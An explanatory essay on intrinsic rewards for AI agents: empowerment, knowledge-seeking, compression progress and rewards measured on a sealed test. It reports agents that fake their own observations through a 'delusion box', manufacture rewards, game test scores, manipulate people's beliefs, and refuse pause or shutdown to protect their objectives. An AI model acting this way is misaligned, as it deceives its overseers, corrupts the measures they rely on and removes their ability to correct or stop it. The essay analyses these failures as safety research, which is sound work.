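If empowerment is a fair measure of an agent's options, a machine could be rewarded for a person's empowerment instead of its own. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that heuristics of this kind could replace Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Yuqing Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's reward in 2020, and Vivek Myers and colleagues scaled the approach up in 2024. The main attraction is that the assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants, because the outcome they want may well be among the many it keeps within their reach.

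Maximizing a person's empowerment may not help them reach their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. One lets the person reach any of four goals. The other blocks all four goals but provides seven switches that do nothing except flip. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment gives them the switches, because these allow more possible histories. With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the first interface, they can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

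Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, while the original definition counts only final observations, but the robot would still favor the board under the original definition. After three steps the board can be in 64 different states (6 bits), whereas the useful interface has only five possible final observations (2.32 bits). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues directed a language model to carry out the paper's derivations, but the counts in this example are easy to check by hand.

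Mutual information also does not depend on which action leads to which result. If someone rewires the lamp so that "on" turns it off and "off" turns it on, the switch still controls one bit. A person who learns the new wiring can control the lamp as well as before, but one who still trusts the labels gets the wrong result every time.

The board is an extreme case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome counted as a possible goal. They ranked the states once by empowerment and once by a score that rises with the person's ability to reach those goals. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. Empowerment is thus a rough guide to useful control under these favorable conditions, and adding options that nobody wants can make it an arbitrarily worse one.

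Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore start from goals. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, discounted for delay. The person's power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

Squaring favors reliable options, so two certain goals count as much as eight goals that each have a 50% chance. The switches on the board count for nothing unless somebody might want them in a particular position. Heitzig and Potham combine several people's scores with a formula that gives the most weight to those with the least power.

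They expect a robot with this objective to follow orders and accept correction. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which uses a similar measure, says the robot might also manipulate people's beliefs, or refuse to be paused or destroyed, when this would increase people's total power. The paper leaves open whether such behavior would be undesirable in that case. But the robot would judge whether people's total power would increase using its own model of what they can do, and a pause is most needed when that model is wrong. The paper calls for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

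### Helping one person at another's expense

Most experiments on human empowerment involve one assistant and one user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander whom the assistant was not trained to help. The three shared a grid of 25 cells with walls and movable boxes. The assistant's reward was the user's effective empowerment over three steps. A comparison assistant inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. The bystander counted as disempowered if their effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

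Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment reward (%) | Bystander disempowered, goal inference (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push adjacent boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

These rates measure how often the bystander lost influence but not how much. An assistant that ignored the bystander could also, by chance, leave them with more or less influence than a random assistant would, so a rate near 50% is weak evidence of a systematic effect. The individual cases are more informative. One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because moving the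 box never helped the user.

The comparison also suggests that goal inference can be worse for bystanders than empowerment. When it could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring assistant disempowered them in nearly every layout. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise to eliminate. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, which may have given the empowerment-maximizing assistant less reason to freeze them.

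An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. With more bystanders, the assistant would need information about the actions open to each of them, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

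### Do universal agents maximize empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a much broader claim. They argue that AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizer, also maximizes empowerment, so that it would seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward that power brings. Their argument goes through Self-AIXI, a version that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. They add a term to its objective for the divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's prediction of its own behavior. They then use this prediction as the decoder in the variational bound, which gives

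variational empowerment = mutual information − divergence

As Self-AIXI learns, its behavior approaches AIXI's and the divergence goes to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that empowerment has reached its maximum.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the divergence is the gap between the estimate and the actual mutual information. When the lamp's decoder improves, the estimate rises from 0.85 bits to 1 bit, but the agent has no more control over the lamp than before. Closing the gap makes the estimate accurate but doesn't lead the agent to places where the mutual information is higher.

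An agent that maximizes reward can end up with no empowerment. Suppose an agent can stay in an open hall, where it has 3.70 bits of empowerment and earns no reward, or enter a booth that gives one unit of reward per step but has no exit, and where every action has the same effect. Once AIXI knows this, it enters the booth. A fully trained Self-AIXI does the same, so the divergence is zero, and its empowerment is also zero. An agent with empowerment as its reward would stay in the hall.

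Hayashi and Takahashi are right that an agent with an empowerment bonus would choose the option with more control when the other rewards are equal, but that follows from the bonus and is not evidence about AIXI. They also extend their warning to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. This treats curiosity and empowerment as a single drive, but they differ. A scientist rewarded only for information gain gets no reward for controlling a lamp it already understands, so it would seek control only where control helps it learn.

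## Whether an ideal knowledge-seeking agent would tamper with its own sensors

Theorists mostly conclude that an idealized knowledge-seeking agent with unlimited computing power would leave its sensors alone. This conclusion depends on how the designer defines knowledge and on whether the agent's hypotheses allow for tampering. Agents that maximize empowerment also score themselves by what they observe, but they have reason to write pictures onto their own cameras, because choosing the pictures counts as control.

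### From AIXI to an agent without rewards

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, represented by a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. An *n*-bit program starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. After each observation, AIXI discards the programs that predicted something else. It then finds the plan with the highest expected total reward up to its horizon, averaging over the surviving programs by weight, and takes that plan's first action. No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output.

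Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objects that AIXI is not fully autonomous, since some teacher has to define its rewards. His knowledge-seeking agent keeps AIXI's hypotheses and its way of planning but replaces the reward with the elimination of hypotheses. In the simplest version its utility is

*u*(*h*) = −*ρ*(*h*)

where *h* is the history of actions and observations, and *ρ*(*h*) is the total weight of the programs consistent with that history. The agent counts this utility only at a fixed distance in the future, so it tries to have as little weight as possible left by then.

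Suppose one lever would split the surviving weight in half and another would split it 90 to 10. After the first lever, half the weight survives whatever the outcome. After the second, 90% survives with probability 0.9 and 10% with probability 0.1, an average of 82%. The agent pulls the first lever because less weight survives on average.

A closely related version uses −log₂ *ρ*(*h*), the surprisal of the whole history. If every hypothesis is deterministic, all uncertainty is reducible, and this surprisal equals the information gained. Orseau proves that, for a class of horizons, the value of the agent's behavior converges to the best achievable in its true environment.

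### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives agents of this kind a way to alter their own observations. It divides the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that sits between that environment and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the incoming observation and passes the output to the agent. At first, it passes everything on unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program. The agents don't know about the box in advance, but Ring and Orseau assume they have explored enough to think it likely that the box exists.

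They compared four agents:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it makes the box output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its observations | The maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, preferably soon | The shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Any predictable sequence |
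| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the hypotheses it eliminates | Nothing, in the long run |

For the reward-seeker, let *P* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tries the box, it expects at least *P* per step. If it doesn't, it expects at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1. The first figure exceeds the second when

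*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

An agent with an average reward of 0.5 therefore uses the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists, and an agent with an average of 0.9 does so at 91%. These thresholds are upper limits because they assume that, if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and not trying earns the maximum reward. If a failed attempt didn't reduce the agent's reward, any probability above zero would be enough.

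The goal-seeker can start using the box at a much lower *P*. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so it may prefer faking the goal quickly to reaching it slowly. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent uses the box once *P* exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

The prediction-seeker uses the box to avoid the errors it would make while learning. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the surviving weight, so the agent can make about 1,000 errors before it masters an environment whose program is 1,000 bits long. It makes none when the box always outputs zeros. According to Ring and Orseau, the agent programs the box as soon as hypotheses that contain a box hold more than half of the surviving weight.

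The reward-seeker can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observation unchanged, so it can still see the world. The other two agents have to replace their observations, so they no longer can. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use.

### Why planted observations teach nothing

Suppose a knowledge-seeker has learned that its world contains a box, and has narrowed the inner environment down to 1,000 equally likely candidates. It could program the box to show a picture of a new galaxy, but all 1,000 candidates predict that the picture will appear, so seeing it eliminates none of them. If the agent instead looks at the inner environment, and half the candidates predict a light while the other half predict darkness, it eliminates 500. More generally, using the box can't reduce the total weight of the remaining environments below that of all environments that contain a box, whereas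 real observations can reduce it toward the weight of the true environment.

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, makes this argument exact for an agent rewarded for information gain. No function of an observation can carry more information about the inner environment than the observation itself, so the box can never increase the expected gain if the agent knows how the box works and which program it is running. The agent might still use the box to run a reversible program, such as one that swaps black and white, because that doesn't reduce the expected gain.

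Ring and Orseau claim only that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not *consistently* use the delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The optimal agent doesn't need to learn, because it already knows the true environment when it predicts the results of its actions, but it still earns utility for observations that would eliminate hypotheses under the original prior. It is like a teacher who knows the answer and chooses the experiments that would best convince a student. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly but don't prove it. A learning agent would have some reason to try the box at first, to find out whether it exists and what it does.

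In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained the intuition behind the result: an agent can easily fake rewards but can't plant new knowledge, because it already knows what it would plant. He also suggested, less confidently, that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

That claim is probably too strong. Suppose an agent's goal is to put out a fire, and its utility depends on the actual state of the inner environment, as its model infers it. The agent gains nothing by making its camera show an extinguished fire, because its model predicts that the real fire will keep burning. The goal-seeker in the table is vulnerable because its goal refers only to observations.

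### Predicting well in a dark room

Even without a delusion box, an agent that only needs correct predictions can enter a dark, silent room and stay there. This dark-room problem is a common objection to theories that explain behavior as the avoidance of surprise, since people and animals rarely do this.

Active inference, a theory in neuroscience that faces this objection, addresses it in two ways. Its agents measure surprise against the observations they prefer, so a hungry animal finds a room without food surprising. They also value plans for the information they expect to gain. They therefore seek information until none is left, and then pursue the observations they prefer.

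The first reply doesn't help against a delusion box, which could supply the preferred observations just as it supplies the reward-seeker's rewards. The second helps only while the agent has something left to learn. After that, only its preferences guide its choices, and it may have reason to use the box.

For a prediction-seeking agent, the delusion box is more convenient than a dark room because it works anywhere and can't be disrupted by someone turning on a light. In a deterministic environment, the agent eventually learns to predict everything without the box and no longer benefits from it, but the box stays attractive in a noisy environment, where the agent would keep making prediction errors without it.

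A knowledge-seeker leaves a dark room once it is sure that nothing will happen there. Orseau warned Muehlhauser against confusing this agent with one that tries to predict all possible futures. The predicting agent might jump into a trap where its observations are always the same whatever it does, because it could then predict them perfectly. The knowledge-seeker assigns no value to such a trap.

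### Noise and the 2013 repair

Orseau also admitted in the interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In random ones, he said, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which could be called self-delusion. If the hypotheses include random environments, *ρ*(*h*) becomes the probability of the whole history. Each toss of a fair coin halves this probability, so the agent's utility rises even though the toss doesn't favor one hypothesis over another.

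Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent called KL-KSA, which maximizes information gain. In slightly simplified notation, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the value of a plan as

*V* = Σ*ᵥ* *w*(*v*) Σ*ₑ* *v*(*e*) log₂ [*v*(*e*) / *ξ*(*e*)]

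Here *w*(*v*) is the agent's current probability for hypothesis *v*, and *e* runs over all the sequences of observations the agent might receive in the rest of its lifetime. Hypothesis *v* gives each sequence *e* the probability *v*(*e*), and *ξ*(*e*) is the agent's forecast, which averages over all the hypotheses. The formula is the expected information gain defined earlier, extended to whole sequences, so it is again zero for the fair coin.

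The definition works with any countable list of hypotheses and any prior. Orseau and colleagues focus on all computable environments, including random ones, with a prior based on Ray Solomonoff's. Solomonoff's prior gives a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ to a hypothesis whose shortest description is *K* bits long. These weights fall so slowly that their entropy is infinite, so it no longer bounds the total information gain. Weights proportional to 2⁻²ᴷ would restore the bound. The prior also determines what the agent considers worth investigating, because a hypothesis with a tiny weight adds almost nothing to the expected gain.

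With this prior, KL-KSA learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. By contrast, Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent generally learns only the value of its own behavior, so AIXI might never find out what is behind a door it doesn't open. Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

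These results don't guarantee that the agent will identify the one true program, which it doesn't need for prediction and often can't find. For example, nothing it observes today can rule out the hypothesis that the lamp's switch will reverse next year. Convergence can also take arbitrarily long.

The agent's avoidance of traps also leaves room for risk, because it weighs a trap against what it might learn. Suppose it can still learn 10 bits elsewhere, and it has one chance to open a door that may lead to a sealed, empty room. Opening the door reveals whether it is a trap, but if it is, the agent loses the 10 bits:

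| Chance of a trap | Information from opening the door (bits) | Expected loss (bits) | Does the agent open it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.469 | 1 | No |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 0.01 | Yes |

If the door stays available and the agent has enough time, its best plan is to learn the 10 bits first and open the door last, when getting trapped no longer reduces how much it can learn.

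### Hooked on noise

Small versions of these agents run in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter used it to compare three knowledge-seekers that differ only in their utility functions, in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The Square agent minimizes the probability of what it observes, as in Orseau's first design. The Shannon agent maximizes surprisal, and the third is KL-KSA.

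In a demonstration called "Hooked on Noise", a maze cell near the start emits random observations. There are so many possible observations that each one is less probable than anything the agents expect to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stop exploring and watch the noise, whereas KL-KSA ignores it and explores the maze normally. The designers built this cell to trap the first two agents, so the demonstration illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

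Even without such a cell, the maze contained some noise from a reward dispenser that paid out with probability 3/4. In one version, the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location. Once the Square and Shannon agents found it, they stayed there, since its payouts were the only unpredictable thing left. KL-KSA had nothing more to learn and wandered at random, so it explored only slightly more of the maze than the others.

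In another version, the agents also had to learn the layout, and KL-KSA's advantage was considerable. In one run it discovered more than 90% of the maze within 440 steps. It still gained information from cells it had already visited, because its model treated each one as a possible dispenser. After ten visits to a cell without a payout, such a model still assigns a probability of 1 in 12 to a payout on the next visit. A detailed but badly chosen set of hypotheses can therefore make a knowledge-seeking agent keep investigating questions whose answers seem obvious to us.

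### Limited computation and flawed models

A real agent can't consider every computable environment. Even a 6 × 6 maze in which each cell is either open or a wall has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to store as a list, so Aslanides and colleagues gave their agents simpler models. The agents also planned only six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures for each decision. An agent with such a short horizon may ignore a room full of information at the end of a long corridor. Results about thorough exploration may therefore not apply to it, although the short horizon alone doesn't give it a reason to fake its observations.

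Leike and Hutter prove that a program can find a nearly optimal action for a knowledge-seeker with a finite lifetime, but only in the limit. The program keeps revising its answer and eventually gets close enough, but it never indicates that it has. They expect no program can do this for the exactly optimal action.

Limited computation also weakens the argument that an agent already knows what observations it would plant. An ideal agent knows the output of every program it could give the box, but a real agent could program the box to show the result of a long calculation it has not done, and would learn something from the result.

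An agent with a flawed model can collect information gain without learning anything, as happens when it wrongly believes a fair coin is loaded. A device could exploit this mistake by showing the agent pictures of the coin landing heads and tails in strict alternation. If none of the agent's hypotheses allows for tampering with its camera, the agent receives 634 bits of information gain from 1,000 pictures.

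An agent that plans with its own model wouldn't look for this device, but one trained on the rewards it has received, as in VIME, could learn to switch it on even if none of its hypotheses describe it. Rewards for prediction error are even easier to exploit, and the button that changed channels in the maze of Burda and colleagues was a crude delusion box.

The argument also does not cover tampering by others. Orseau told Muehlhauser that agents would generally have difficulty noticing changes to their own memories. An agent with no reason to deceive itself could still believe false evidence that someone else had planted.

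### When the agent can die

Nothing in the original delusion-box setup can harm the agents. Ring and Orseau then put each agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. They also add a survival agent for comparison, which earns a utility of 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent may stop exploring. If the environment briefly deletes the agent's code whenever the agent tries a certain action, the agent eventually stops taking that action permanently, even if the action later becomes safe.

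With a delusion box, the reward-seeker can give itself the maximum reward as long as its code is intact. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the code can change only by being replaced with a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing and earns nothing. The reward-seeker then earns 1 exactly when the survival agent does, so the optimal versions of both agents behave identically.

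The prediction-seeker has a similar reason to protect its code, but it can't see approaching threats while the box replaces its observations. The goal-seeker has the same problem and might first look for a safe place to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could secure one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

The knowledge-seeker also has reason to protect its code, because a modified version might no longer choose informative actions. But survival alone isn't enough for it, as Ring and Orseau show with a related agent that earns a reward of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent would see only predictable zeros, so the agent must stay intact to earn anything. However, even an intact agent earns nothing if it can predict everything around it, so it would have to leave a sealed vault where an agent that sought only survival could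 stay.

This argument holds only if there is no noise. If the vault contains a television with enough random channels, the surprise-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 at almost every step while its code is intact, so it has as much reason to stay as the survival agent does. KL-KSA learns nothing from a television it already understands, so it would still have reason to leave.

A knowledge-seeking agent accepts more risk when it has less left to learn. Suppose it could safely learn 10 more bits, and an expedition carries a 20% chance of destroying it before it learns anything more. The expedition is worthwhile if it offers more than 2.5 extra bits, because 80% of 12.5 is 10. If the agent could safely learn only 0.1 more bits, it would accept the same danger for anything over 0.025 extra bits. Its drive to survive therefore weakens as it runs out of things to learn, whereas the survival agent's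 never does.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it stays interested in the real environment and behaves as its designers intended. But the agent's utility function doesn't distinguish between accidental destruction and a deliberate shutdown by its owners. If each would deprive it of 10 bits of information, it has the same reason to prevent both.

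## Whether an agent can manufacture its own discoveries

Compression progress is the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a shorter description of its past. An agent rewarded for this might generate its own reward by building puzzles and then reading the answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, raised this objection when Schmidhuber spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He argued that an agent maximizing compression progress would build devices that encrypt long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key.

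The account of this exchange comes from Yudkowsky, who remembers Schmidhuber proposing compression progress as the right goal for an AI. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live from the talk, instead describes a theory of human curiosity, art and humor. The difference matters because a theory of human taste could withstand the objection if people also have other motives, whereas a machine whose only goal is compression progress has no other motives.

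### A million bits from a short key

Suppose a device picks a random 256-bit key, uses it to encrypt a million ones, and displays the result. With a good cipher, the output looks like fair coin tosses to anyone without the key, so the agent needs a million bits to store it. Once the device displays the key, the agent can replace those bits with an instruction to encrypt a million ones using that key. This saves about a million bits, minus perhaps a few thousand the first time to describe the cipher.

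The device has to pick the key because Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it does and sees. If the agent chose the key itself, its history would contain the short description from the start, and there would be no bits to save through compression.

Each new key can earn the agent another million bits of reward. Schmidhuber's formula might prevent this, because it tests the old and the new compressor on the same history, including the key. A compressor that had already learned to look for keys and apply them to earlier data would shrink the new block without improving, so the reward would be zero. But the agent could probably get around this easily by changing the cipher or the way the device displays the key.

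Over a lifetime, the rewards add up to the total number of bits the observations took to store when they arrived, minus the number of bits the whole history takes at the end. An observation therefore yields the most reward if it looks random when it arrives and later turns out to contain almost no information. The device produces such observations, so its reward comes close to the maximum for a data stream of that length. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery, and by that definition every revealed key is one. *Driven by Compression Progress* also describes curiosity as a desire to "create or discover" regular data, so the theory doesn't rule out making the data oneself.

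The agent sees a real device displaying those bits, so the trick requires no tampering with sensors. A delusion box, by contrast, feeds the agent false observations.

The 2026 restatement by Herrmann and Schmidhuber has the same weakness. They consider an object most interesting when it allows a shorter description of what the agent has already stored. A random key is incompressible by itself, but it lets the agent compress a million earlier bits. Their result that recent progress predicts further progress would also direct the agent back to the device, where it has always just made progress. They suggest that a mature agent should learn which kinds of data tend to keep yielding progress, but such an agent would correctly learn that the device's data does.

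### Why people would find this boring

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) reports and analyzes a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk made in 2009. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a longer random-looking sequence, in this case *n* bits into 2*n*. An agent stores the output, then looks up the seed and saves about *n* bits. Increasing *n* can make the saving as large as one likes, yet most people would find it very uninteresting.

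Looks concludes that people must weight compression progress by the importance of the data, with a lot of weight on faces and personal relationships and none on a pseudorandom sequence. A designer could build the same weights into an agent, although the theory would lose some of its elegance. The weights would block Rayhawk's example, but the designer would have to decide in advance what is worth understanding.

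Looks's second caveat is about how people value delayed rewards. Learning agents usually discount rewards by a fixed factor per step of delay, which keeps their preferences consistent over time. People and many animals discount roughly hyperbolically, dividing a reward by one plus the delay. Suppose someone can have 5 units of enjoyment in one minute or 8 units in three minutes. They value these at 2.5 and 2, so they take the smaller reward. Ten minutes earlier, they would have valued them at 0.42 and 0.57 and planned to wait. Looks suggests that people therefore prefer experiences that limit how fast they can take in new patterns, even when a perfectly patient observer could get more compression progress elsewhere. He offers no experiment to support this.

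Schmidhuber discussed these points with Looks. The 2008 theory already includes one possible fix, a version that also penalizes the compressor for its running time, but whether this helps depends on how much computation the agent can do.

### Why the trick needs limited computation

An agent with unlimited computing power can find the key without seeing it, by trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys and keeping the one that reproduces the start of the display. A wrong key matches the first 300 bits with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, so after 300 bits the agent has almost certainly found the right one and can predict the rest of the million bits. An ideal compressor also has no room to improve, so the agent makes no compression progress at any point.

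No physical agent can do this, because a computer that tested 10¹⁸ keys per second would need more than 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe. Wagner (2001) makes the general point in *Perfect compression and true randomness*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, using the example of a long file generated from a 128-bit key. The shortest description of the file is the key plus a brief account of the cipher, but finding it would mean breaking the cipher. Perfect compression would therefore require breaking every existing code.

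Looks considers an agent that may count a program for this search as its description of the data, even though the agent could never run the program. If running time is ignored, the program is as short as a description that uses the seed, so revealing the seed saves nothing. If the agent adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, Looks estimates a gain of about log *n* bits. This estimate seems to leave out the part of the sequence the program must store to recognize the right seed. Storing that part takes about *n* bits, and the search time adds another *n*. Once the agent has the seed, the description takes roughly *n* bits, so the gain should be closer to *n*. For the 256-bit key, that is about 256 bits instead of a million.

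The agents Schmidhuber had in mind can't use this escape because they have to run a compressor to test it. Looks himself notes that the principle is meant for agents with too little computing power to search through seeds.

An ideal agent rewarded for information gain would earn at most 256 bits from the device, because all keys are equally likely and the uncertainty about them is 256 bits. It would collect nearly all of this from the display itself, before the device revealed anything, and it would earn nothing if it already knew the key:

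| Agent and reward | During the display (bits) | When the key appears (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited computation, surprisal | 1,000,000 | 256 |
| Limited computation, compression progress | 0 | about 1,000,000 |
| Unlimited computation, compression progress | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited computation, information gain, key unknown | about 256 | about 0 |
| Unlimited computation, information gain, key known | 0 | 0 |

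An information-gain agent would still earn up to 256 bits from each new random key if its hypotheses included individual keys, but nothing if they covered only the rules the device follows. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe information gain and compression progress as closely related and expect their results to largely carry over from one to the other, but for this device the two rewards differ by a factor of about 4,000.

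### Measuring progress on a hidden test

The device works because the agent chooses the data on which its progress is measured. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, take that choice away. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimizes it. In their June 2026 preprint, the agent learns from whatever data it likes, but the reward depends on its world model's predictions for a fixed, hidden set of test items. If *E*ₜ is the model's average surprisal on these items after step *t*, the reward is

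*r*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ − *E*ₜ

A decline in performance gives a negative reward. When the rewards from *t* steps are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did in the proof of the ceiling on information gain, and only *E*₀ − *E*ₜ remains. If the average surprisal goes from 4 bits to 3, back up to 3.5 and then down to 2, the rewards are 1, −0.5 and 1.5. They add up to 2, which is how much the model improved. This result holds for every possible history, whereas the ceiling on information gain holds only on average. Discounting later rewards prevents exact cancellation, but the total still can't exceed the largest possible improvement.

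Yudkowsky's device earns nothing under this rule, unless decrypting its output happens to help with the hidden items.

Noisy test items also yield only a limited reward, because a model's average surprisal can't fall below the items' irreducible uncertainty. Mittal and Gupta call this limit the entropy floor. If the test consists of tosses of the loaded coin, an agent whose model starts with a forecast of 0.5 can earn at most the 0.531 reducible bits, however long it studies the coin. With a fair coin and the same starting forecast, it can earn nothing.

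A real test set is finite, so luck can make a model look better than it is. Let Δ be the largest gap between measured and true performance for any model the agent could reach. At worst, the first model looks worse than it is by Δ and the last looks better by Δ, so the total measured reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, regardless of the number of steps in between.

For *N* possible models, *n* test items and a loss between 0 and *R*, a standard theorem says that with probability at least 1 − *δ*

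Δ ≤ *R* √(ln(2*N*/*δ*) / 2*n*)

The experiments capped the loss at about 4.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 1,000 possible models, 512 test items and *δ* = 0.05, the allowance 2Δ is at most 0.94 nats. Four times as many items would halve it. The measured gap shrank in proportion to *n*⁻⁰·⁵²⁷, close to the predicted *n*⁻⁰·⁵.

This bound is very loose for neural networks. Even a network with a million weights that can each take only two values has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 512 test items, the formula gives a Δ of about 120 nats, although the loss can't exceed 4.6. Reducing Δ to a tenth of the loss range would take about 35 million items. The true gap may be much smaller, because training reaches only some of these settings, but tightening the bound this way requires showing which ones. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the guarantee is empty for a model able to memorize the test.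 They used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to check the cancellation, the 2Δ bound and the entropy floor, but not the theorem about finite sets of models.

### Four ways to break the guarantee

If the reward counts improvements but treats declines as zero, an agent can collect it repeatedly by learning something, forgetting it and learning it again. In a test of this cycle, the model ended slightly worse than it began, with a total change of −0.072, yet the reward added up to 1.417. Chartouny and colleagues propose rewarding the absolute value of the change, which would be even easier to exploit because the agent would also earn reward for forgetting.

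*Scoring the agent on its own data.* Progress measured on the agent's training data was between 29 and 30, while progress on the hidden test was only 0.72 to 0.74. In a more extreme setting, performance on the hidden test got slightly worse. Schmidhuber's compression progress also scores the agent on data it has chosen. Each step compares two compressors on the same history, but that history keeps growing, so the rewards don't add up to the difference between two scores on one test.

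An agent tested repeatedly on the same items can learn about them even if it sees only its scores. It can try many small random changes to its model and keep those that raise the score. Some of these changes will fit quirks of the test items. Mittal and Gupta gave an attacker 8,000 tries against 200 items. Measured progress exceeded true progress by 3.24, above the allowance of 1.64, in all 20 runs. With 3,200 items or more, the attack never crossed its threshold.

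They also tried four ways of releasing less information. Drawing a fresh sample of items for each score reduced the excess to 1.37, which is below the allowance but still a lot of false progress. Rounding the scores, giving only one score, and using a "ladder", which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, each reduced the excess to zero. However, coarse scores can hide small but real improvements from an honest learner.

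The experimenters made a model memorize 24 test items by training it directly on them. The model appeared to improve by 2.39, but its performance on fresh items fell by 1.50.

The guarantee also covers only the quality of the model's probabilities, not how many answers it gets right. In another test, the experimenters adjusted a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. Its loss changed but its accuracy did not. An agent could therefore earn some reward by becoming better calibrated, which is a real improvement but perhaps not the one its designers wanted.

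### The puzzle experiment

Mittal and Gupta compared rewards using programs that generate small colored-grid puzzles in the style of the ARC benchmark, where the solver has to work out how one grid turns into another. Of the puzzle families, 24 had a learnable rule and 8 were pure noise. At each of 5,000 training steps, a scheduler chose which family to train on, favoring those that had recently earned more reward. They used the same scheduler for every reward, and it would efficiently exploit any reward that could be gamed.

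The table gives averages over 20 runs. "Random choice" picks families with equal probability, and "learnable only" is told in advance which families are noise.

| Reward or rule | Grid cells predicted correctly (%) | Training spent on noise (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress on the hidden test | 38.7 | 21.9 |
| Random choice | 37.6 | 25.0 |
| Random network distillation | 37.1 | 25.1 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 34.7 | 17.9 |
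| Prediction error | 33.8 | 50.4 |
| Learnable only | 39.1 | 0 |

Rewarding prediction error led to the noisy-TV problem again, with half the training spent on noise. Rewarding progress on the hidden test gave the best result apart from the rule that was told which families were noise, but it beat random choice by only 1.1 percentage points and spent almost as much of its training on noise. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module spent less time on noise and still learned less, so avoiding noise is not enough. Random choice beat all three older curiosity rewards. There was little to gain, since even the rule that was told which families were noise beat random choice by only 1.5 points.

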